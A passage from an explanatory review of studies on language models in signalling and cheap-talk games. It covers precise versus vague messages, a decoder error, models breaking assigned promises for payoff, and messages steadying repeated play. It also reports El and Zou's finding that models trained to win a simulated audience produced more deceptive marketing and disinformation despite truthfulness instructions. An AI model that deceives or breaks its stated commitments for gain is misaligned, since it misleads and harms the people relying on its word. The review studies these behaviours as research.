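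The main limit of the study is that its receiver was not a player. Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected each model's messages, fitted a rule to predict the state from the message as accurately as possible, and used the prediction as the receiver's action. When a model adds 0.12 to the state in its messages, the fitted rule subtracts it, and the model has no chance to respond.

Against this receiver, a sender that announces the state plus its bias loses b², or 0.0144 at a bias of 0.12. If it said only whether the state was above or below 0.26, as in equilibrium, it would lose 0.0496. Vague messages protect a sender's credibility only when the receiver wouldn't believe precise ones, and this receiver could decode any precise claim. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do in a setting where vagueness helps the sender. The models also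 had no information about how the receiver would interpret their messages, so we can't say that they chose precision because it gave them a higher payoff.

A further condition tested whether the models could produce the equilibrium if asked. The prompt described equilibrium messages as dividing the states into intervals and gave the number of intervals, but not the boundaries.

| Model | Messages that stated a correct equilibrium interval |
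|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% to 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% to 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 | 20% to 64% |
| The four models without reasoning | almost none |

Each row gives the range across the four positive biases. At a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5's messages implied boundaries of 0.1803 and 0.5118, compared with 0.18 and 0.51 in theory. Following the hint raised the sender's loss against this receiver in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

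A model could state the right intervals without working them out, since the formula for this game is standard and probably appears in the training data. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a prompt that gave two intervals too many, a number for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the true intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 mostly replied with labels such as "Interval 9" that fitted the wrong number, so it may have been computing the partition or only producing one to match the prompt.

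### An error in the decoder

The first version of the analysis gave quite different results for the reasoning models. The *decoder*, the rule that turned messages into actions, took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from that number to the state. This worked while the messages were bare numbers. Once the prompt mentioned intervals, a single model might write "Interval 7" in one message, a range from 0.51 to 0.74 in another, and a plain number in a third. The decoder treated 7, 0.51 and the plain number as values on the same scale.

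The decoding errors were most visible for GPT-5.5. At a bias of 0.01, it stated the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium to six decimal places in 80% of its messages, but the original decoder recovered only two intervals and gave a score of 0.17. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues wrote separate rules for ranges, labels and plain numbers, the same messages gave six intervals and a score of 0.54, compared with 0.53 for the equilibrium.

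The numbers in the original analysis were consistent with each other, so the analysis alone could not have exposed the mistake. The researchers found it with a cruder method, searching each message for a stated interval and checking whether it was an equilibrium interval for the given bias and contained the true state. The percentages in the table above come from this check, which involves no fitting. A second planned procedure, which counted intervals, also failed because its penalty for extra intervals was so large that it could never report more than two.

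Lowe and colleagues had shown that a pattern in the messages can make agents look as if they are communicating when they are not. Here a poor decoder caused the opposite error, making an informative sender seem to convey almost no information.

### Promises that somebody else made

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on announcements about their own next move in six one-round games for groups of three to five. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player who volunteers gets 0, while one who doesn't gets 1 if somebody else volunteers but loses 5 if nobody does. In the public goods game, each player starts with five tokens and may put any number into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and shares equally. The other four games involve splitting a restaurant bill, going to a bar that may be crowded,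 fishing a lake that may collapse, and working on a joint project whose reward depends on whoever works least.

The researchers told each model what it and the others had announced, then asked what it would actually do. They covered every possible combination of announcements, asked each question five times and kept the most common answer. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

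But Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements to the models, so that every model would face the same temptations. Many of the announcements were moves that no sensible player would choose, and the prompt also told the model to maximise its payout. A player that ignores all announcements and never puts a token into the pool will "break its promise" in five of the six cases, because it keeps its word only when the assigned announcement was zero. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of dishonesty. Testing whether an announcement affected a model's choice would require knowing what the model does when it has announced nothing.

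The breakdown by consequences is more useful. Each percentage is how often a model broke its promise in the way described when it could have.

| Effect on the model's own payoff | Effect on the group | How often models did it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | No harm | 72.9% |
| Gain | Harm | 38.4% |
| No gain | Benefit | 27.7% |
| No gain | No benefit | 19.3% |

A player can make a harmless gain, for example, by dropping out after everybody has announced that they will volunteer. Models took such gains about twice as often as gains that hurt the group, although the prompt mentioned only their own payout. The games may explain part of the difference, because the opportunities for harmful gains were mostly in the public goods game and the restaurant game.

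The rates hardly changed with the size of the group. The students in Charness's study also kept or broke their promises depending on the payoffs, but they had written their own notes.

Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most of these explanations did not acknowledge departing from the announcement. The researchers infer that the models were optimising payoffs without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving. The prompt asked for only "brief reasoning", so not mentioning the promise is weak evidence that a model hadn't considered it.

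### Messages in repeated play

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, play games with the same partner for ten rounds. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift and Harmony. In Snowdrift, a player does best to defect against a cooperator and to cooperate against a defector. In Harmony, cooperating is best whatever the other player does. The researchers described each game in six ways, for instance as a business matter or a social one. They ran 100 pairs for each combination of model, game and description, both with and without messages, or 19,200 pairs in all. In the runs with messages, each partner wrote its own one-sentence message before every round.

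Messages reduced how often players changed their action from one round to the next, from an average of 63.8% to 18.9%. Play became significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and significantly less steady in five, all in social or team settings.

The average conceals large differences between the models. The last two columns come from a control experiment in which Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the text that the model read just before acting. These columns show by how many percentage points each kind of text reduced expected switching, compared with no text.

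| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Removed by partner's latest message | Removed by unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | −0.8 | 2.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Without messages, Qwen and Granite mostly alternated between the two actions every round, whereas a player choosing at random with fixed odds would switch at most half of the time. They did so even in Harmony, where alternating can only lose points. The large average effect of messages therefore comes mostly from correcting this odd behavior in two models.

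The unrelated sentences were statements such as "the sky is blue." They worked as well as the partner's real message for Falcon, so a large part of the message's effect on that model came from having some text to read. The partner's message was clearly better than the unrelated sentences only for Qwen. Every model became less steady when the researchers presented the unrelated sentences as the partner's words.

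Play also became more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, which had the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's, cooperation rose from 59% to 82% of moves, and the average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74 a round. That fits the idea that promises can help when players meet again. But in Harmony, where players don't need to trust each other, cooperation rose almost as much, from 70% to 90%, so some of the gain in the prisoner's dilemma may have come from the same steadying effect and not from trust.

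Lorè and colleagues also looked for the cause inside two of the models. In Qwen, they measured how internal activity differed between messages proposing mutual benefit and messages putting the speaker's own score first, then removed that difference while the model chose its actions. Removing it at one layer raised switching in the prisoner's dilemma from 6% to 70%. They did not try removing a random component of the same kind in complete games, so the effect might not be specific to what the messages said.

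None of this measures honesty. An agent that promised to cooperate in every round and defected in every round would count as perfectly steady.

### Training a model to persuade

The models in these three studies did not learn from their payoffs, which were only numbers in a prompt. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained two open models with 8 billion parameters, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on their success with an audience. Given facts about a product, a political candidate or a news story, a model wrote a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post. Another language model, playing many different people, judged competing texts, and training pushed the writer towards the texts that this simulated audience preferred. El and Zou then compared the texts with the facts the model had been given.

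| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models became less accurate even though they had instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so a large percentage can be a small absolute increase. They are the results El and Zou highlight, not an average over all their runs.

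A seller who wants the sale whatever the product is worth resembles the sender who always wants A, so in equilibrium buyers should ignore her claims. These claims did influence the simulated audience, because it never found out that it had been misled and never became more sceptical. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' receiver, by contrast, corrected for any exaggeration without reducing its own payoff. Cai and Wang's students fell between the two, since they discounted what they heard but still lost money by listening.
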